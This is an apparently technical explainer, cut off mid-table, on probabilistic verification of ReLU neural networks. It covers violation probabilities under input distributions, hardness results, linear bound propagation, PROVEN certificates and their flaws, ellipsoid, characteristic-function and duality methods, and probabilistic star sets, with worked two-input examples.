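# The probability that a neural network violates a property under a given input distribution

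## From a fraction of inputs to a probability of violation

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is the study of how likely a network is to violate a stated requirement when its inputs follow a stated probability distribution. It grew out of ordinary neural network verification, which checks whether any input can cause a violation. A network that steers aircraft away from each other may give bad advice in one encounter out of ten or in one out of ten billion. In both cases, ordinary verification would report only that a bad input exists.

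### Networks, properties and yes/no verifiers

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel values, and passes it through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is "on" if z is positive, which leaves it unchanged, and "off" if z is negative, which makes the output zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear function of its input. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input always gives the same output, so the only randomness is in which input arrives.

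A property is a condition that the output must meet for the inputs under study. Those inputs usually form a box, meaning that each input variable has a lower and an upper limit. An input in the box that breaks the condition is a violating input. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network has five input variables describing the geometry and speeds of an encounter, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. It issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ACAS Xu properties is that the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest of the five when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system.

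A yes/no verifier either finds a violating input or proves that the box contains none. These results are called SAT and UNSAT, because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the negation of the property. Such tools have become strong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen of them, with benchmarks that go up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It also reports that even on six much smaller image classifiers, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reached a 1,000-second cutoff on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions.

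### Counting the violating inputs

An UNSAT result proves that the network never violates the property in the input region, but a SAT result shows only that at least one violation exists, and SAT is the result to expect for large networks. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it is useful to know how large the risk is. This also matters when comparing models. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that two networks may both be labeled "unsafe" even though one has a single small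 patch of violations and the other has violations throughout the box.

In a companion paper of the same year, *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) turned the yes/no question into a counting question. The problem still takes a network, a box and a property, but its output is now the number of inputs in the box that violate the property. To make the set of inputs finite, they placed a grid over the box, which can be as fine as the machine's arithmetic allows. The violation rate is the number of violating points divided by the total number of grid points. On a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a grid step of 0.01, they counted 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%.

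The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether the box contains a violating input and then whether it contains a safe one. If both exist, it cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half, until every piece is either wholly safe or wholly violating. The method is slow. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the count took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. It also hit the 24-hour limit on ACAS Xu, whereas α,β-CROWN needed about eight seconds to find one violating input in several of the same networks.

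### From volume to probability

For a continuous box of inputs, the violation rate uses volume instead of a count. If B is the box and V is the set of violating inputs, the rate is the volume of the part of V inside B divided by the volume of B. It weights every point in the box equally, whether or not that input ever occurs.

To weight the points one needs an input distribution, described by a density p(x) that is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. The violation probability is the integral of that density over the violating set:

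P(violation) = ∫_V p(x) dx

Webb and colleagues proposed this quantity as a measure of robustness. The violation rate is the special case in which the input distribution is uniform on B. The density is then 1/volume(B) inside the box and zero outside, so the integral reduces to the volume of V inside B divided by the volume of B. Marzari and colleagues interpret their rate as the chance that a uniformly drawn input violates the property, though choosing a uniform distribution is itself an assumption about which inputs occur.

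*BaB-prob* (2025) decides whether the output meets the specification with at least a required probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability of meeting the specification, which is one minus the violation probability. A narrow enough range also settles the decision, unless the true probability exactly equals the required one.

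A violation probability of zero means almost the same as UNSAT. If no input violates the property, the probability is zero under every distribution on the box. But a violating set can be a single point or a thin surface with no volume, and then a verifier correctly returns SAT even though the integral is zero.

### A network one can solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds:

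y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

The property is that y must not exceed 1. When both inputs are negative, both units are off and y is 0, so the property holds. When only one input is positive, y equals that input, so the property is violated when that input exceeds 1. When both are positive, y equals x1 + x2, so the violating inputs lie beyond the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1.

Suppose first that the inputs are uniform on the square from −3 to 3, which has area 36. In each of the two cases with one unit on, the violating inputs fill a 2 by 3 rectangle, so together they have area 12. The quarter where both inputs are positive has area 9, and all of it violates the property except a corner triangle of area 0.5. The total violating area is 20.5 out of 36, so the probability of violation is about 57%.

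The normal distribution, or bell curve, is determined by its mean μ, where the curve peaks, and its standard deviation σ, which sets the curve's width. The area under the curve up to a point t has no elementary formula, so we look it up using the cumulative distribution function Φ. For a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), Φ(t) is the probability of a value of at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. For any other normal variable, this probability is Φ((t − μ)/σ), where (t − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations t lies above the mean.

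Now let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables. The probability that x1 exceeds 1 while x2 is negative is (1 − 0.841) × 0.5, and doubling it to include the mirror case gives about 0.159. Both inputs are positive with probability 0.25, but this includes the safe corner triangle, whose probability must be subtracted. The joint density is the same in every direction from the origin, so rotating a shape about the origin doesn't change its probability. Four copies of the triangle form a tilted square, which can be rotated upright so that each side is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 from the centre. The square has probability (2Φ(0.707) − 1)² ≈ 0.271, and the triangle has a quarter of that, or 0.068. The probability of violation is therefore 0.159 + 0.25 − 0.068, or about 34%.

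Finally, suppose the inputs are still independent, but each has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Each input now exceeds 1 with probability about three in 100,000, because 1 is four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of the piece where both inputs are positive has no simple closed form, but numerical integration gives about one in 100,000.

| Input distribution | One unit on | Both units on | Violation probability |
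|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the square from −3 to 3 | 33.3% | 23.6% | 56.9% |
| Standard normal | 15.9% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| Normal, mean (−1, −1), standard deviation 0.5 | 0.006% | 0.001% | 0.007% |

The network and the violating set are the same in every row, but the probability of violation varies by a factor of almost 8,000. The calculation treated each activation pattern, meaning which units are on and which are off, as a separate case. This is easy with two units and four patterns, but each additional unit doubles the number of possible patterns.

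The gap between a box and the inputs that really occur also arises outside toy examples. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studies control policies with an internal memory. Most points in the box of memory states could not result from any history of the agent, so uniform sampling from the box includes situations that cannot happen.

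### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems where one can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The counting counterpart of NP is #P (read "sharp P"), where the task is to count the solutions. A count also answers the yes/no question, since a solution exists whenever the count is above zero.

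Marzari and colleagues proved that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, using a translation from logic into networks that goes back to the original NP-completeness proof. The translation starts with a formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true/false statements to hold. With true encoded as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if any of a clause's three statements is true and 0 if all are false. The network adds these values over all clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula holds, and that output is defined as the violation. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input and vice versa, so a fast method for counting violating inputs would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula. Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to count these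 solutions since the 1970s and do not believe there is one.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that a method for arbitrary input distributions must also handle the uniform one, for which the problem is already #P-hard. Probabilistic verification is therefore #P-hard too, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. An algorithm that computes the exact violation probability of every network in time that grows only moderately with the network's size is unlikely to exist.

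The hardness depends only partly on networks being large or contrived. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the yes/no problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, if the network may be deep. It also shows that counting is #P-complete with three units per layer, but only for inputs from a certain finite set; whether this extends to all real inputs is open. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, at least in the worst case, the hardness does not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights that a little random noise would destroy. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact yes/no verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

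These hardness results do not imply that the probability is intractable to compute for a given trained network. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical networks, and Boetius and colleagues add that #P-hardness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. The results also apply to exact answers, and a guaranteed range or a good estimate may take far less computation.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

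Many of the methods that need less computation use linear bound propagation, which computes two linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from below and above over a region. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version.

Start with one unit, and suppose its incoming sum z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on and its output is z; if u is at most 0 it is always off and its output is 0. Only when l is negative and u positive does the kink of the ReLU fall inside the range. There CROWN draws a line above the kinked curve, through its two end points:

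upper line: u/(u − l) × (z − l)

Any line a × z with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the curve. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the line and the curve.

We bound a whole network by working backwards from the output. For an upper bound, we replace each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound, we do the opposite. After each layer, the expression is linear in the values of the previous layer, and we continue until it contains only the inputs. The amount of computation grows polynomially with depth and width. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

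In the example network on the square from −3 to 3, each unit has l = −3 and u = 3. The upper line is (z + 3)/2, the lower line is z, and adding the two units gives

x1 + x2 ≤ y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 3

The input certainly violates the property where the lower function exceeds 1, which is a triangle of area 12.5. It is certainly safe where the upper function is at most 1, which requires x1 + x2 ≤ −4 and gives a triangle of area 2. The violation rate therefore lies between 12.5/36 and 34/36, or about 35% and 94%. These bounds are correct but too loose to be very useful, since the true value is 57%. Cutting the square along x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 makes the bounds exact, because no unit then has its kink in the interior of a piece and the lines coincide with the ReLU.

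Linear functions are also convenient when the inputs are normal. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so one evaluation of Φ gives the probability that it exceeds a threshold. Since ReLU(z) is at least z, the output y is at least x1 + x2 for all inputs, including those outside the square. For standard normal inputs, that sum exceeds 1 with probability 1 − Φ(0.707), or about 24%, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the true 34%.

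### Sound, complete and probably sound

A method is sound if its bounds always hold under its assumptions. It is complete if it settles every question of its class in finite time. Linear bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. For example, the range from 35% to 94% does not settle whether the violation rate is below 50%. Repeated splitting can make the method complete, but it increases the running time.

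A probably sound method can return a false bound, but only with a small probability that the user sets in advance. Marzari and colleagues present such a method alongside their exact count. Each run makes random choices and produces a candidate lower bound on the violation rate, scaled down so that it exceeds the true rate with probability below 2^(−β), for a chosen β. The method keeps the smallest candidate from t independent runs, which exceeds the true rate only if all t candidates do. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability of this is below 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. For one ACAS Xu network and the "clear of conflict" property, the method gave a lower bound of 2.35% and an upper bound of 5.22% on the violation rate, each with at least 99% confidence.

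In that result, 2.35% is a lower bound on the share of the box that violates the property. The 99% refers to the method's own random draws, and it would apply even if the network had no violating inputs.

Soundness is a property of the algorithm, and a program that implements it can still give wrong results because of rounding or bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a tool still in early development. They also note that when an input is very close to a property's boundary, whether it violates the property can depend on how the computer evaluates the network.

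### Probabilities over something else

Research on Bayesian neural networks uses much the same vocabulary for a different question. The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random, which gives a probability distribution over networks that represents uncertainty about what the training data support. The probability of a violation is then taken over the weights, possibly with the input held fixed. Boetius and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because networks have far more weights than input dimensions, so the distribution has far more dimensions.

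Randomized smoothing is easier to confuse with this report's subject, because its randomness does enter at the input. To smooth a classifier, an engineer adds normal noise to each input many times and uses the most frequent class as the answer. The third row of the table could describe this procedure applied to the example network at the input (−1, −1), with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The integral is the same, but the engineer chose the noise as part of the system, so nobody needs evidence that it matches the world. The resulting guarantee is about how far the input can move before the majority answer may change. If the row instead describes an input distribution, that distribution does need evidence, because it could be wrong about which inputs the network will receive in use.

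## Closed-form bounds around a single input

The simplest input distribution to analyse is one known input plus random noise. The input might be a photograph, with noise from rounding, preprocessing or the surroundings. The property is that the noise does not change the network's answer. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that linear bound propagation can bound the violation probability with almost no extra computation, because the only step after propagation is to evaluate a formula.

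### From a linear bound to a probability

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let x0 be the undisturbed input, c the class the network assigns to it, and t another class. The margin g(x) is the score of c at x minus the score of t at x, so it is positive when c scores higher than t.

We first choose a radius ε and form the box of all inputs whose variables each lie within ε of their values in x0. CROWN then supplies two linear functions that enclose the margin everywhere in the box:

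L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x), where L(x) = A·x + d

An ordinary verifier computes the lowest value of L in the box. That value is L(x0) − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in A. If it is positive, no noise inside the box can make the network predict t. The largest ε for which it is positive is the worst-case radius.

Now let X be the noisy input. Whenever L(X) is positive, g(X) must be positive too, and an event cannot be more probable than another event that it implies. The same argument applies to U, so

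P(L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(U(X) > 0)

The outer two probabilities no longer involve the network. They concern weighted sums of the noise, which probability theory handles well.

Weng and colleagues call the left-hand probability the "confidence" of the certificate, and most of their results are for 99.99%. This is a probability over inputs, so class t beats c on at most one noisy copy in 10,000, on average. It is not a statistical confidence like the one Marzari and colleagues report, because the method draws no samples. Each certificate also covers only one rival class. With ten classes, adding the 0.01% failure probabilities for the nine rivals gives a probability of at most 0.09% that the answer changes.

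### Independent bounded noise

Suppose the noise in each input variable is independent of the rest, has mean zero and never exceeds ε in size. Write m for L(x0), the value of the lower function at the undisturbed input. Then L(X) is m plus a sum of independent terms, and the i-th term lies between −|A_i|ε and |A_i|ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a sum strays far from its mean. For positive m it gives

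P(L(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²))

where ‖A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If m is zero or negative, the formula gives no guarantee at all. Weng and colleagues also require the noise to be symmetric, but Hoeffding's inequality does not need this.

The gain over the worst case comes from replacing ‖A‖₁ with ‖A‖₂. A worst-case proof requires m to exceed ε‖A‖₁, while a 99.99% certificate requires m to be at least 4.29 × ε‖A‖₂, since exp(−4.29²/2) is about 0.0001. If all n weights have the same size, ‖A‖₁ is √n times ‖A‖₂. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784 and √n = 28, so for fixed linear functions the certified radius could grow by a factor of 28/4.29, or about 6.5. The worst case occurs only when every pixel is off by the full amount in the most harmful direction, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. Errors cancel less when there are few inputs, and with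 fewer than 19 equal weights the Hoeffding certificate is weaker than the worst-case proof.

### Gaussian noise

If X follows a multivariate normal distribution with mean x0, no inequality is needed. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, even when they are correlated, so

P(L(X) > 0) = Φ(m / √(AΣAᵀ))

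Correlation can change this number a lot. With 784 equal weights and equal variances again, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of pixels makes the standard deviation of L(X) 8.9 times what it would be under independence, because small changes shared by all pixels, such as a change in brightness, do not cancel.

The conference version, *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019), reports almost identical certified radii for correlated and independent Gaussian noise. For one small convolutional network, the radius is 0.14265 with correlated noise and 0.14261 with independent noise. The correlations in that test must have had very little effect on the weighted sums, so the test is weak evidence about noise with a strong common component.

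### The certified radii

The 2018 experiments used trained networks from earlier work on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 values each). In the table, 2×20 means two layers of 20 units. The noise is independent and bounded, the linear functions come from CROWN, and each radius is an average over 10 test images.

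| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Radius at 5% | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×20 | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST 3×1024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 47.1% |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR 5×2048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR 7×1024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

These gains are far below the factor of 6.5 that the formula allows for MNIST, or the factor of 12.9 that it would allow for 3,072 equal weights. They are smaller because the linear functions change as the box grows. A larger box widens the range of every unit's incoming sum. More units then have the kink of the ReLU inside their range, and the line above the kink lies further from the curve. The resulting errors pass from layer to layer, so they reduce the gains most in deep networks.

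The 5% column shows how much this effect dominates. A certificate that tolerates a failure probability of 95% needs m to be only 0.32 × ε‖A‖₂, about a thirteenth of what 99.99% requires. Yet for the larger CIFAR networks the radius grows by less than 1%. At that radius the lower function has fallen almost to zero at x0, where there is no noise and the true margin hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues suggested in 2019 that deeper networks have looser linear bounds and more variance, and the 5% column suggests that the looser bounds are the main problem.

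Better linear functions increase the gain. With an older method that requires the two lines for each ReLU to be parallel, the gain was 61.4% for the smallest network and 1.6% for CIFAR 7×1024. In the 2019 version, the certified radius was 3.5 times the worst-case radius for a two-layer convolutional network with a smooth activation function, but less than 2% larger than the worst-case radius for a seven-layer network on a larger image dataset.

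The size of the noise in the experiment is unclear. The Hoeffding formula uses the same ε for the box and the noise, but the description of the experiment limits the noise to the worst-case radius. The worst-case proof already shows that noise this small can't change the answer, so the larger radii are informative only if the noise grew with the box.

In another of the 2019 experiments, Weng and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images with random noise, using at most 300,000 samples. On eight small MNIST networks, uniform noise of up to a quarter of the pixel range changed the answer for between 7% and 92% of the images. These percentages count images for which an attack succeeded, so they do not give the chance that a single noisy copy is misclassified.

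The later paper *BaB-prob* tested a reimplementation of PROVEN on 30 images per network with Gaussian noise. The task was to decide whether the correct class beats one rival with probability at least 95%. PROVEN averaged at most 0.05 seconds on each of the MNIST and CIFAR networks. It settled 70% of the problems for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, but only 7% for one with ten hidden layers of 1,024. Splitting each problem into cases raised these figures to 100% and 57%, but took up to two minutes per problem.

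### The mass outside the box

The functions L and U enclose the margin only inside the box, whereas Gaussian noise has no limit. Outside the box, L(X) can be positive while the true margin is negative. A valid certificate has to allow for this:

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(L(X) > 0) − P(X outside the box)

P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(U(X) > 0) + P(X outside the box)

The 2018 preprint has no such term. Instead, it requires that 99.7% of the distribution lie inside the box, referring to the rule that a normal variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time. So in the experiments, each pixel's standard deviation is at most a third of the worst-case radius. The 2019 version repeats the rule and also lacks the term. Both versions write the normal formula with an approximation sign.

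The rule is correct for one variable, but an image is inside the box only if all its pixels are. With 784 independent pixels and a box of three standard deviations on each side, the input mass inside the box is 0.9973 to the power 784, or about 12%. The linear functions are not known to hold for the other 88% of noisy images, so a nominal guarantee of 99.99% falls to about 12%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, the input mass is about 0.02%, which leaves almost no guarantee.

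The loss would be smaller if the standard deviation stayed at a third of the worst-case radius while the box grew. For a two-layer convolutional ReLU network on MNIST, the certified radius under independent Gaussian noise was 1.53 times the worst-case radius. The box would then extend about 4.6 standard deviations and leave about 0.4% of the noise outside, which is still about 40 times the 0.01% that the certificate allows.

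One easy repair is to widen the box. With 784 independent pixels, a box that extends 5.3 standard deviations on each side leaves only 0.01% of the probability outside, although the linear functions become looser. The other repair is to truncate the noise at the edge of the box. The guarantee then holds for the truncated noise, but truncating each pixel at three standard deviations discards most of the original distribution. *BaB-prob* also truncates, but to a region that holds 99.7% of the joint distribution.

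The example network from the previous section shows the effect of the missing term. For standard normal inputs, one pass over the square from −3 to 3 gave

x1 + x2 ≤ y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 3

As before, the lower function exceeds 1 with probability 0.240. The upper function exceeds 1 when x1 + x2 > −4, which has probability Φ(4/√2) = 0.998. These are the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability before correcting for the mass outside the square, which is about 0.5%. The true value is 0.341. The lower bound needs no correction, because the lower function is valid outside the square too. Adding 0.005 to the upper bound takes it above 1, which makes it uninformative.

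The uncorrected answer was true in that case, but it is false when the inputs have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Three standard deviations around the mean give a square from −2.5 to 0.5, where the upper function is (x1 + x2 + 5)/6. This function exceeds 1 only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, so the uncorrected upper bound is 0.0011%. The true violation probability is about 0.007%, more than six times as large. The formula ignores inputs outside the square, and all of the violations occur there. The corrected upper bound is 0.54%, which is loose but valid.

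### Confidence ellipsoids

Another way to handle unbounded noise is to leave the tail of the distribution out of the analysis. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) choose a region that contains the input with probability at least p and try to prove that the network is safe on the whole region. If they succeed, the output is safe with probability at least p.

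For normal inputs in n dimensions, the region is an ellipsoid around the mean. Its size comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of n squared standard normal variables. The method also works if only the mean and covariance are known, but Chebyshev's inequality then gives a larger ellipsoid, with a squared radius of n/(1 − p) measured in standard deviations.

The hard part is to enclose the network's outputs for all inputs in the ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues replace each equation y = ReLU(z) with three conditions that are together equivalent: y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. They add an inequality for each pair of units, based on the fact that all units apply the same function. An optimizer then searches for multipliers that combine these conditions into a proof that the outputs lie in a second ellipsoid, whose volume it minimizes. This optimization problem is a semidefinite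 program, a type of optimization over matrices in which every local optimum is a global optimum.

Requiring the whole region to be safe is much stricter than necessary. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the unsafe ones lie beyond a flat boundary. If the boundary is 1.64 standard deviations from the mean, 95% of inputs are safe. But in 784 dimensions, the ellipsoid method can certify 95% only if the boundary is at least 29 standard deviations away, because the 95% ellipsoid extends that far in every direction. With the ellipsoid from Chebyshev's inequality, the boundary must be at least 125 standard deviations away.

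The problem already appears in two dimensions. In the example network with standard normal inputs, the largest violation-free disc around the origin has radius 0.707. It contains 22% of the distribution, so even a perfect enclosure would prove only that the violation probability is at most 78%. Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound for a disc of this size.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 units. It has not scaled well to larger networks. A layer of 1,024 units has more than 500,000 pairs of units, each with its own multiplier. In the tests for *BaB-prob*, the method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR network. It also failed to certify any of 24 true statements about toy networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of ten units.

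### Characteristic functions

In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) aim to compute the output distribution itself rather than a bound. They represent the distribution of each variable X by its characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit and E is the average. The characteristic function is the Fourier transform of the density, and it exists for every distribution, including the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

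If a linear layer computes y = Wx + b, the characteristic function of its output is φ_y(t) = exp(it·b) φ_x(Wᵀt). For a single unit, the effect of the ReLU also has an exact formula, which involves an integral called the Hilbert transform. After the last layer, another known integral converts the characteristic function into the probability that the output stays below a threshold.

The weak point is the step from single units to a whole layer, because the ReLU formula gives each unit's distribution separately, while the next layer's distribution depends on their joint distribution. Pilipovsky and colleagues multiply the separate characteristic functions, which is correct only if the units are independent. The units are independent in the example network, where each receives its own input. In an ordinary network, the units of a layer share their inputs, so they are dependent even when the inputs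 are independent. For example, if two units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second, the output is always zero. But if x is standard normal, treating the units as independent gives a probability of about 11% that the output exceeds 1.

The experiments are consistent with an error of this kind. Pilipovsky and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks with two Cauchy inputs and ten hidden units, and compared their results with 10,000 samples per network. The average error was 0.10 with coarse numerical settings and fell to about 0.02 with finer ones, staying between 0.021 and 0.026 across the five settings that needed the most computation. Sampling error can explain only about a quarter of what remains. Pilipovsky and colleagues attribute the errors to the numerical integration and expect them to vanish with exact arithmetic, but exact arithmetic would not remove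 an error caused by treating dependent units as independent.

In their largest network, which had two inputs and five hidden layers of 50 units, the computed distributions of individual units looked close to the sampled ones. *BaB-prob* describes the method as computationally impractical for deep and wide networks and lists the independence assumption as a limitation. Without a bound on the error from that assumption, the result is an approximation and cannot serve as a sound certificate.

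### Duality for sets of distributions

The Hoeffding certificate covers a set of noise distributions, since it needs only independent noise with mean zero and a known limit on its size. The other methods described so far need the distribution, or at least its mean and covariance. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) starts from a set of distributions and gives a guarantee that holds for all of them. It uses a form of Lagrangian duality, which replaces a hard maximization with a series of easier ones whose maxima add up to an upper bound on the original one.

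For an ordinary network the argument is short. Let x_k be the values at layer k when the network processes an input, with K the last layer. Let s(x_K) be 1 if the output violates the property and 0 if it does not. Choose any functions λ_1 to λ_K, one for each layer. Then

s(x_K) = λ_1(x_1) + [λ_2(x_2) − λ_1(x_1)] + … + [s(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)]

because everything except s cancels. The average of the left side over random inputs is the violation probability. On the right, we keep the average of the first term and replace each bracket with the largest value it can take. The result can only be too high, so it is a valid upper bound whatever functions we chose. A numerical optimizer then adjusts the functions to make the bound as low as possible. The best possible functions would make it exact, but finding and evaluating them is as hard as the original problem.

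In the example network, we can take λ_1 to be the sum of the two ReLU outputs, which is y itself. The only bracket is then s(y) − y, which is never positive because s is 1 only when y exceeds 1. The violation probability is therefore at most the average of y, which is 0.80 for standard normal inputs. A linear λ_1 uses only averages from the distribution, which limits how tight the bound can be.

Berrada and colleagues therefore add an exponential term to λ_1. To bound the term's average, they assume that the noise is independent across inputs and sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. One calculation then covers every noise distribution that meets these conditions. The method also requires bounded inputs, so it cannot handle untruncated Gaussian noise.

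The test with random inputs used a convolutional network of 9,972 units trained on MNIST. The network should be less confident about out-of-distribution images than about digits, even when noise is added to the out-of-distribution images. The results are reported as guaranteed AUC, a proven lower bound on the probability that a random digit receives higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution image. The worst-case bound, which uses only the limits of the noise, gave 5.4%. Linear functions gave 5.6%, and the exponential term raised the guarantee to 23.2%. This is clearly better than the worst-case bound but below the 50% that random guessing would achieve.

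The sub-Gaussian condition probably had little to do with the improvement. The noise was limited to ±0.04 and σ was 0.1. Any mean-zero noise within ±0.04 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.04, so the condition excluded only noise with a nonzero mean. The improvement came from assuming independent noise with mean zero, as in the Hoeffding certificate. Setting σ to 0.04 would have given a tighter bound for the same set of distributions.

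The same study covers networks with up to 11.8 million units, but those tests randomize the network's weights or switch off units at random. For random inputs, the only evidence on scale is the network of 9,972 units, which took about 16 minutes. *BaB-prob* does not include the duality method in its comparison.

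## Adding up Gaussian mass over the network's linear regions

Linear bound propagation is loose because of undecided ReLU units, whose incoming sum can be negative or positive. We can avoid this by dividing the inputs into regions where no unit switches between on and off. The network is exactly linear on each region, so the part of the region that violates the property has flat sides, and the violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of these parts. StarV, a Python tool from the University of Florida and Toyota's North American research group, does this for normally distributed inputs and stores the regions as star sets.

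### Star sets and probabilistic stars

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm, and a condition on m coefficients α1 to αm. In the definition that *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses for its study of random dynamical systems, the set contains every point

x = c + α1v1 + … + αmvm

whose coefficients meet the condition. For ReLU networks the condition is a list of linear inequalities, written Cα ≤ d. The square from −3 to 3, for instance, is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inequalities −3 ≤ α1 ≤ 3 and −3 ≤ α2 ≤ 3.

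The analysis needs two operations, and both take little computation when sets are stored as stars. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, moves the centre to Wc + b, turns each basis vector v into Wv, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Cutting a star along a flat surface only adds an inequality. The affine step takes much more computation when polyhedra are stored as lists of walls or corners. In *NNV*, an earlier yes/no tool, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that their polyhedron method timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks. Their exact star method settled one property for all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds.

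In a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, the coefficients are random. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it as a star set together with a multivariate normal distribution for α. Its probability is

P(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ)

The inequalities cut off part of the normal distribution without rescaling the rest, so a ProbStar usually has a probability below 1. Every piece keeps the coefficients of the starting set through every layer, so its probability is always an integral over the original input distribution.

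### Four pieces by hand

The earlier example has the network y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), independent standard normal inputs, and the violation y > 1. Its starting star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no inequalities yet, so x1 = α1 and x2 = α2.

The unit that receives x1 can be active or inactive, because α1 can have either sign. We therefore split the star into two copies. We impose α1 ≥ 0 on the first, which keeps its x1 coordinate, and α1 < 0 on the second, whose x1 coordinate becomes zero. For the unit that receives x2, we split both copies again by the sign of α2. The output layer sums the two coordinates. Finally, we impose y > 1 on each of the four pieces.

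| Units on | Output y | Violating part | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the x1 unit | α1 | α1 > 1, α2 < 0 | 0.079 |
| Only the x2 unit | α2 | α1 < 0, α2 > 1 | 0.079 |
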